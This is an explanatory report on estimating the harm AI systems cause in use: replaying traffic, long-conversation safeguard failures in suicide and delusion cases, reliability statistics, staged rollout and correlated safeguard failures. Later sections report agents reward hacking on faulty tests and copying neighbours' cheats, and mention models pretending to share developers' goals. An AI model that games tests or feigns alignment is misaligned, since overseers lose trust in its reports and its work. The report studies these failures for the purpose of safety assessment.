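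The simulation is hardest to get right for agents, whose failures depend on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses during coding tasks by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had no extra information, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services raised this to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. But a session can look real without producing failures at the real rate, so the forecasts still need checking against actual use.

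### Critical cases in ordinary traffic

Evaluators can replay enough conversations to find many critical cases if those cases are fairly common. If 1% of uses are critical, 200,000 replays would include about 2,000 critical cases. System A would fail about 400 of these and system B about 40, which is enough failures to measure either rate well.

Much rarer cases can still dominate expected harm. Suppose that in one use in 100,000 a failure would cause a million units of harm, and that the system fails in a fifth of these cases. They would add 2 units to the expected harm per use, as much as all of system A's critical failures. Yet 200,000 replays would include only about two such cases, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the system would fail in none of them.

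The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher threshold, because one odd reply may not stand out. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations from after GPT-5.4's release, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000. At that rate, they would expect 20 examples and almost certainly get at least ten. For the roughly 200,000 conversations they had from GPT-5.2, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.01% before release. At ChatGPT's volume, a failure with a rate just below 0.003% would happen about 70,000 times a day.

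Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds 10 false failures per 100,000 replies, more than twice the observed rate of 4.6 for extremism. The grader also checks only whether a reply belongs to a category, so the correct forecast of 15.9 for violent wrongdoing doesn't show whether those replies were trivial or dangerous.

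The sample also excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and "temporary chats", which don't appear in a user's history. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects they find most sensitive, such as suicidal thoughts or abuse. If so, a random sample of the remaining traffic underestimates how common some critical cases are, and a larger sample would have the same bias.

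### Combining traffic with hard tests

Deliberately hard tests fill part of this gap. Evaluators can use a sample of traffic to estimate how common critical cases are, and a test made up of those cases to estimate how often the system fails in them.

Suppose a sample of traffic contains 200,000 conversations, 40 of them critical, and the system fails in 10% of critical cases. The sample would contain about four critical failures, so an estimate of the harm from critical cases based on it alone would have a standard error of about 50%. If evaluators use the sample only to count critical cases, and measure the failure rate on 500 separate critical cases, the standard error falls to about 21%. Most of the remaining error comes from the count. Counting doesn't require new replies from the system, so evaluators could classify the openings of a million conversations, which would cut the standard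 error to about 15%.

This works only if the test cases resemble the critical cases in real use. Evaluators therefore have to choose them for their severity, not because earlier models failed on them. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are useful for checking whether models have improved on known weaknesses, but OpenAI warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. Reweighting can't correct this, because nobody knows how much a model's failure on a conversation raised the chance that the conversation was included in the test.

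Williams and colleagues tried to convert these scores to real rates by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed all the hard prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 11.4, much closer to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in one sample by replaying more of the conversations in which serious misbehaviour is likely and correcting for this afterwards, but they leave this to future work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the two separately. One set of hard tests covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger becomes clear only from the whole exchange. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour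 as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting severe flags separately makes the simulation more informative about harm, although 54,000 tasks can't rule out failures rarer than about one in 18,000.

### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see a company's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent ChatGPT data. Predictions from the public data about which of two models would misbehave less were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

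WildChat was two to three years old by then, so this also tested how well old traffic predicts new behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the old traffic worked best for ordinary conversation. About two-thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. For six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work, they report errors about 37 times larger than for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they give for a group made up mostly of the same six. Larger errors are still plausible for these six, because the old conversations contain little of the work that people now give to agents.

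Models' everyday failures on WildChat prompts may also help predict dangerous ones. Sheahan and Carroll had a model judge 15 models' replies to these prompts. Eleven of the 15 also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing high-stakes misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those 11 almost identically (correlation 0.97). But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as poor handling of uncertainty. In that case, the agreement wouldn't show that ordinary conversations can be used to predict how a model behaves when the stakes are high.

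### Users and uses that arrive after release

Forecasting from past traffic relies on future traffic being similar. This was roughly true between successive GPT-5 models, but Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even without such a change, rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations, which reduces the error from gradual change but can't account for a new tool or a new group of users.

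If the new users bring more of a familiar kind of case, evaluators can reweight existing results. If they publish the failure rate and severity for each stratum, a hospital or a bank can apply its own mix of cases. Evaluators can also calculate expected harm for several plausible future mixes, so they don't need an exact forecast. At least one of those mixes should include a larger share of critical cases, because people are likely to trust a system with more as they gain experience, as Claude Code's users did when they let it run for longer without approval.

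Past traffic contains no examples of entirely new uses, so evaluators can't estimate the harm from these uses by reweighting it, but they can calculate an upper limit. If new uses make up a share e of future use, and the worst failure among them does a harm of s_max, they add at most e × s_max to expected harm per use. Suppose system B gets a tool for making payments, which people use in one task out of 1,000, and a wrong payment does a harm of 1,000. Until someone tests the tool, the limit on the added harm is 1 per use, more than four times B's existing expected harm of 0.23.

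Tests written for the new tool can lower that limit before release. As in the previous section, 299 distinct and realistic tests without a wrong payment would put B's failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, lowering the limit to 0.01. Evaluators would still have to guess how often people will use the tool, and for what. A restricted first release can provide some of that information while few people are exposed. OpenAI did this inside the company with GPT-6 Astra, restricting access at first and later making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. The first users may be more careful or more expert than later ones, so evaluators should check the mix of cases again each time access widens.

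## How risk changes as use continues and grows

A wider release changes the number of uses as well as the mix of cases, and developers usually improve the system along the way. To see the combined effect, divide the system's life into periods, such as months or years, and add up the harm:

Total harm = Σ N_t × (p̄_t × s̄_t + Cov_t)

Here N_t is the number of uses in period t, p̄_t and s̄_t are the average failure rate and average severity, and Cov_t is the covariance between failure and severity. The part in brackets is the expected harm per use from the first section. All four quantities can change over time, but developers usually track only the failure rate.

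### A system that improves while harm grows

Suppose system A's developers halve its failure rate every year on both routine and critical cases. Satisfied users bring it more work, and more of that work is critical. A failure still has a severity of 1 in a routine case and 1,000 in a critical one.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Critical share of uses | 1% | 5% | 15% |
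| Failure rate in routine cases | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Failure rate in critical cases | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Overall failure rate | 1.19% | 0.98% | 0.96% |
| Average failure rate × average severity | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Failure-severity covariance | 1.88 | 4.51 | 6.05 |
| Expected harm per use | 2.01 | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Total harm | 2 million | 10 million | 30 million |

The failure rate falls on both kinds of task and overall, but total harm rises fifteenfold. Critical failures cause nearly all of the harm, and critical uses grow sixtyfold, from 10,000 to 600,000, while the critical failure rate falls by a factor of only four. To keep total harm at its first-year level, the developers would have had to cut the critical failure rate to about 0.33%.

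The sum includes only harm from the system. If people used to do the same critical work themselves and failed in 10% of cases, the system in its third year does less harm than they did, even though its total has risen. Someone choosing between people and the system should compare expected harm per case. The total matters more to those who have to deal with the harm, such as an insurer or an emergency service.

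### Safeguards in long conversations

Long chatbot conversations are the best-documented example of risk that changes with use. The same sum applies within a conversation, with each reply counted as a period. Harm grows quickly if later replies are more likely to fail and the person is in more danger by then.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. If someone mentions suicidal intent, for example, ChatGPT may correctly refer them to a crisis line at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

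There is less evidence on whether people in danger also have the longest conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, about 20,600 per person. They looked for people who had come to harm, so the logs can't show how common such conversations are. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, or either side expressed romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or may result from long use.

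Tests can easily miss long conversations. If 1% of conversations have 400 messages and the rest have 4, the long ones contain about half of all messages. But if an evaluator picks conversations at random and scores one reply from each, only about 1% of the scored replies will come from the long ones.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be more than a million a day. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably. It did not report how long the conversations were.

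OpenAI also estimated that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of the company's guidelines on suicide and self-harm. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, 91% of responses met the guidelines, up from 77%, so the failure rate fell by about 61%. On a new set of difficult long conversations, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable.

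A long conversation gives a model many chances to fail. If 5% of replies failed independently, a conversation with 20 replies would include at least one failure 64% of the time. The real figure may be much lower, because failures probably cluster and should be rarer in ordinary traffic than in a test of hard cases. Evaluators should still report reliability per conversation as well as per reply.

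Signs of danger can also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

In long single conversations, safe-response performance improved by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, it improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. The tests were again deliberately hard, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If the 50% improvement means 1.5 times as many safe responses, at most two-thirds were safe before, because the share can't exceed 100%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably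 contained errors that ChatGPT could carry into later conversations.

### What independent tests found

Other researchers have found that longer conversations can weaken safeguards. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. At each user message, the researchers gave a new model the real conversation up to that point and had another model judge its reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

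When Moore and colleagues controlled for similar behaviour in the chatbot's earlier replies, adding 100 messages to a conversation lowered the rate at which it discouraged harm by about four percentage points, but had no clear effect on how often it facilitated harm. Newer models weren't always safer. The share of replies that promoted delusions rose from 32% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% with GPT-5.4. A developer therefore can't assume, as in the example of system A, that each version will fail less often on the same task.

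Most of the earlier replies in the replayed conversations came from GPT-4o, so the replay method tests how a model handles a conversation that has already gone wrong. A newer model might have kept the conversation from getting that far. The judging model's labels also matched human labels only 78% of the time.

Length may have this effect partly because a model keeps building on what it has already accepted. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared distressed users with and without delusions. Models intervened more as distress rose if the user had no delusions, but with users who had delusions, they tended to intervene less the longer they had gone along with the user's premises (correlation −0.44). *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language grew over repeated exchanges, but that intervening during the conversation could reduce it.

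Failures don't always become more common as danger increases. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found 54.8% of harmful responses in the first two stages of a crisis, when people expressed distress indirectly, but it also found severe deterioration at the most extreme stages. The 54.8% is a share of all harmful responses, not a failure rate, so it depends partly on how many replies each stage contained.

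A model can also become too distant. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and Paeth, 2025) found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of suicide risk. An evaluator who counted only harmful content would miss this. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) cites evidence from psychotherapy and crisis lines that ending contact abruptly can do harm, although nobody has shown that a particular chatbot rule causes such harm.

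*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and Jiang, 2026) tested three models under sustained pressure and concluded that single-message tests can't establish whether safeguards will last. Morrin notes that harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, but even the longer tests are much shorter than that. According to *K-Bench* (2026), the VERA-MH benchmark uses simulated conversations of 20 turns, and OpenAI's October test had 40.

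Several families and US states have sued OpenAI over such conversations. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported one suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits in October, with a wider range of claims. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (KQED) covered the families' cases in December. The complaints contain allegations, not findings, and like incident databases, they can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT fails.

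### What a clean record shows

Most deployed systems have a far better record than these conversations suggest, and people often treat a long period without serious failures as proof of safety. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much such a record shows. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system's failure rate and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

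t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For an observer judging only by the track record, one year without failure gives a 50% chance of another and a 9% chance of ten more. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years of running a single copy, to have even odds of a billion more. Someone with good reasons to trust the design can be more confident, but at such extreme levels of reliability, nearly all the confidence has to come from those reasons.

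Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new estimate. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults take longer to appear.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini later stressed that no single numerical limit applies to all systems. For example, cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, although evaluators then have to ask whether the simulation and its scoring are correct.

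The formula applies only if future use resembles past use. The same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 nobody knew how to calculate reliability in one setting from reliability in another. Near-identical successes are also weaker evidence than varied ones, as with the variants of a single case in the medical tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that treating tests as independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

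### Increasing exposure in stages

A developer rarely needs to prove at launch that a system will be safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type, which may eventually make hundreds of millions of flights but only about a thousand before certification. Regulators could first ask for confidence in six months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights go well, they support confidence in another six months with a larger fleet.

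Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how large each stage can be. Suppose that, before a system enters use, an assessor gives it a probability P of having no dangerous faults at all. It then completes some amount of use without an accident. The probability that it will also complete k times as much further use is

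[P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the record so far. Nobody knows x, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that gives the lowest answer. A system with frequent failures would probably have failed already, and one with extremely rare failures will probably continue to run safely. The worst case lies between them.

The table shows the P that an assessor needs for 95% confidence in no accidents during the next stage.

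| Size of the next stage, compared with the clean record | Initial probability of no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much use | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

The risk estimate therefore depends in large part on evidence from before release. If the next stage of use is 100 times as large as the record of use so far, that record adds almost nothing to the estimate.

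The stages are measured by amount of use, so they pass more quickly as use grows. With P at 92%, two clean years with five vehicles support ten more years with the same five. If the manufacturer instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will complete that much driving in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps this period from falling below 15.4 months, which leaves more time to spot problems.

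If use keeps doubling at regular intervals, a longer clean record doesn't provide support any further into the future. Total use to date doubles at the same intervals, so reaching six times the present total always takes about 2.6 doublings. If a product's use doubled every six months, its clean record would provide about 15 months of support, whether the product had been in use for two years or ten.

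These numbers don't apply directly to chatbots, which already fail in some conversations and are too complex for anyone to believe they have no dangerous faults. In this statistical model, a single accident also removes all confidence that a system is free of such faults. Bishop and colleagues consider the model best suited to simple systems in controlled settings, or to the early use of more complex ones. An AI agent's payment function might qualify if strict checks outside the agent's underlying model limited what it could do. For most other uses, evaluators have to estimate a failure rate.

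*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the summary of a talk on autonomous vehicles, argues that relying on accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, and that phased releases have the same problem. This objection is strongest when there is little other evidence. With P at 50%, a clean record supports additional use equal to only a fifth of the use so far, and people in the first stage are exposed before there is any record. Small stages limit the number of people at risk, but they can't replace testing before release.

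### Routine experience and critical work

A record built mostly on routine cases is weak evidence about critical ones, and Littlewood and Strigini's formula can quantify the difference. Suppose an assistant has completed 10,000 uses without a failure, but only 20 of them were critical, and 500 of the next 10,000 will be critical. Applying the formula to all uses gives a 50% chance of no failures in the next 10,000. Applying it to the critical uses alone gives a chance of 20/520, or about 4%, that none of the next 500 will fail.

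The 4% figure is based on the assumption that success in routine work provides no information about critical work, which may be too pessimistic. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) develops a way to count past experience as partial evidence after conditions change. In one example, an autonomous vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. Under the paper's assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

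Moving from routine to critical work is more like moving from summer to winter. An assessor who expects failures to be likelier where they do more harm can't also claim that critical work is no riskier than routine work. The record from routine work would then count for much less than in the driving example, and perhaps for nothing.

### Keeping growth within the evidence

Developers should therefore track the number of critical uses as well as the total. This doesn't require much data unless critical cases are very rare. In a random sample of 2,000 uses, a critical share of 1% would give about 20 critical cases, with a typical sampling error of four or five. If the share doubled, the sample would contain about 40, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

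They also need to record how serious each failure was. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied vehicle logs that recorded failures but not whether each was a missed danger or a false alarm. Assessors using such logs could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they tried to be cautious.

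An AI system needs new tests when it gains a new permission, even if the model and its users stay the same. An error in a draft email is harmless if someone reads the draft first, but the same error may do serious damage once an agent can send emails itself. Developers can work out what each past failure would have done under the new permission. They can also have the agent propose real actions without carrying them out, and count every proposal that would have done harm as a failure. Bishop and colleagues similarly prefer to count potential accidents where the data allow it, so that assessors don't have to wait for real ones.

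Developers can then size each stage by its number of critical uses. If each stage at most doubles the total so far, going from 100 critical uses to 100,000 takes at least ten stages. Exposure can also mean the length of each use. Morrin recounts that Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chatbot sessions in 2023 after finding that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

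Each stage has to last long enough for slow harms to appear. A two-week trial can't include a conversation that goes wrong over three months, however many people take part, so developers need to keep following the first users after later stages begin.

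## When safeguards and copies fail on the same cases

A staged release limits how many uses a faulty system can reach, but developers still rely on safeguards to stop individual failures within each stage. Many systems have more than one. Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards gives the share of failures that get past both only if the failures the first one misses are no harder than average for the second to catch. Under that condition, two safeguards that each miss 5% of failures would together miss 0.25%.

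Suppose one failure in ten is hard to spot, and each of two safeguards misses half of the hard failures but catches all the others. Each safeguard then misses 5% of all failures. Even if the two work independently, a quarter of the hard failures, or 2.5% of all failures, will get past both. That is ten times the 0.25% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

### Difficulty as a shared cause

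Software engineers worked out the general result in the 1980s. Some critical systems ran several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that the versions would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

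P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so on average the versions fail together at least as often as multiplication predicts. They fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In the example above, E[θ]² is 0.25% and the variance is 2.25%, which add up to 2.5%.

More versions don't always help. If each version has a 60% chance of failing on some input, a majority vote among three fails 65% of the time, and a vote among eleven fails 75% of the time.

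Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

This is the identity from the first section, with a second failure in place of severity. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the two safeguards in the example each had trouble with a different tenth of failures, no failure would get past both.

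In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) think a negative covariance is unlikely in practice. They also describe the 1985 model as essentially conceptual, because it is hard to estimate how difficulty varies across all the inputs a program might receive. The formulas explain why multiplying failure probabilities gives the wrong answer, but evaluators still have to measure the size of the error.

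### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known measurement. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

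The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Using two universities didn't prevent this, since the common faults the researchers analysed all involved programs from both.

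About half of the faults affected more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem are harder than others, or that compilers and tests are better at catching faults that only one person makes. If the second explanation is right, ordinary testing leaves behind the faults that safeguards are most likely to share.

The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. A program counted as failing a case if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs that failed together may have given different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson conclude that extra versions may still be useful, but that calculations that assume versions fail independently can overstate the benefit.

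### A reviewer who misses the critical errors

A safeguard can also look much better than it is when the hardest cases are the most harmful ones. In the first section, system A failed in 1% of routine cases and 20% of critical ones without safeguards. Suppose a human reviewer checks its work and misses 5% of its errors in routine cases and 60% in critical ones. The reviewer may miss more in critical cases because such cases are unfamiliar to them too, or because the evidence of an error is harder to see.

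If an evaluator planted errors in randomly chosen cases, the reviewer would miss about 5.6% of the errors, because 99% of cases are routine. The middle column is this miss rate multiplied by system A's overall failure rate and the average severity.

| | Multiplying the averages | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses with a failure that gets past the reviewer | 0.066% | 0.17% |
| Expected harm per use | 0.0073 | 1.20 |

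The true number of failures is 2.6 times the prediction, but expected harm is about 165 times the prediction. Most failures that get past the reviewer are critical, although most of system A's failures are routine.

Even without the reviewer, multiplying the averages understated system A's expected harm by a factor of 15. The reviewer accounts for the remaining factor of 11 in the gap. Review stops 86% of failures but reduces expected harm by only 40%, from 2.01 to 1.20.

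Planting errors that match system A's own failures would give a miss rate of 14% and the correct number of unreviewed failures. But multiplying that number by average severity would still underestimate expected harm by a factor of 64. As with automatic graders, the evaluator has to measure the reviewer's miss rate separately for routine and critical cases.

### When nobody knows how failures overlap

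If evaluators know only how often each safeguard fails, they can still put limits on how often both do. These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p_a + p_b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p_a, p_b)

If two safeguards each miss 5% of failures, between 0% and 5% of failures get past both. At 5%, both miss the same failures, so the second safeguard adds nothing. The minimum is above zero only when safeguards are poor. For example, if one misses 70% of failures and the other 60%, at least 30% get past both.

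Real programs have reached the upper limit. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the mistake about points on a line made one program fail 231 times in a million cases and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. They therefore failed together 37 times, when about 0.01 joint failures would be expected if their failures were independent.

Srivastava recommends using these bounds unless someone has demonstrated independence. Evaluators can get a narrower range by testing both safeguards on the same failures. If a single safeguard catches all 59 failures in a test, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of failures. To be equally confident that a pair misses fewer than 0.25%, they need about 1,200 tests without a joint miss. Multiplying the two safeguards' 5% limits also gives 0.25% and takes more than 1,000 fewer tests, but it assumes that the safeguards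 fail independently, which the additional tests would have checked.

### One power cut and hundreds of cars

Copies of a system share its weaknesses, so a condition that makes one fail can make many fail at once. This doesn't change the expected harm per use, but it makes the worst days worse. Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any day. If the cars stall independently, the chance of ten or more stalling on the same day is less than one in a million. If they stall only because of a shared condition that occurs one day in 1,000, the average number of stalls is the same, but all 1,000 cars stall together about once every three years.

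On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

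Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems in the first hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The fleet had 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. Not all of these were at dark traffic lights, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

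San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA, instead reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate car. It also reported that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The power cut therefore made stalls more common and each stall potentially more harmful.

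Testing one car at a time could easily have missed this problem. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Each car's request for help was a reasonable precaution, but all the cars relied on the same remote team.

A shared team can also give little warning that it is near its limit. Suppose it can answer 100 requests a minute and normally gets 50. If a small power cut raised that to 90, the team could still respond without much delay. At 120 a minute, the queue would grow by 20 every minute, and after half an hour 600 cars would be waiting. These numbers are invented, and real queues would grow more slowly once waiting cars stopped making new requests. But the pattern is consistent with Waymo's statement that its procedure had worked in smaller outages.

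Waymo has since added alerts for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power. Other shared conditions have caused trouble since then. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

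### Failures that agents copy

Copies can also fail together because one imitates another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies AI agents that cheat on programming tasks. Each task included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade working around it, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. One agent in each network was a planted cheater, and every agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

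Some tasks may have made all agents more likely to cheat, which could explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%. But Vaid also ran experiments that changed only what agents saw. For the model used in the networks, adding one accepted cheat to a record of teammates' work raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was so high because the agents' instructions stated that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

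A safeguard can block a cheat and still leave an example for other agents to follow. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In the networks, early warnings held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed that the system had accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 20% if the record omitted whether it had been accepted.

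The results may not apply to other kinds of work, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating in the networks didn't persist on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments didn't measure severity, so they show how failures can spread but not whether the most harmful ones spread furthest.

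### Choosing safeguards that fail differently

Littlewood and Miller's result suggests choosing a second safeguard that catches what the first one misses. Suppose system A's developers can add either a second reviewer like the first or an automatic limit on what the system may do. The limit misses 30% of routine failures but only 10% of critical ones. If the safeguards fail independently within each kind of case, the second reviewer reduces expected harm from 1.20 to 0.72, and the limit reduces it to 0.12. The limit is a much better choice, even though its average miss rate is about five times the reviewer's.

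Safeguards that look different may still share a weakness, just as the AI weather models tended to miss the same records. Popov and Littlewood point out that some kinds of testing, such as comparing two versions' outputs to find faults, can make each version more reliable while making their remaining failures more alike.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether methods for making AI systems behave as intended fail on the same cases. To show why this matters, they consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

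Dung and Mai compared seven safeguards against seven conditions that might make one fail. Three of the safeguards are relatively cheap: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that pretends to share its developers' goals and a sudden jump in ability. A developer who combined them would therefore get much less protection than one might expect from three safeguards.

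Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's analysis, only one condition clearly affects both: a model may apply what it learned in alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations.

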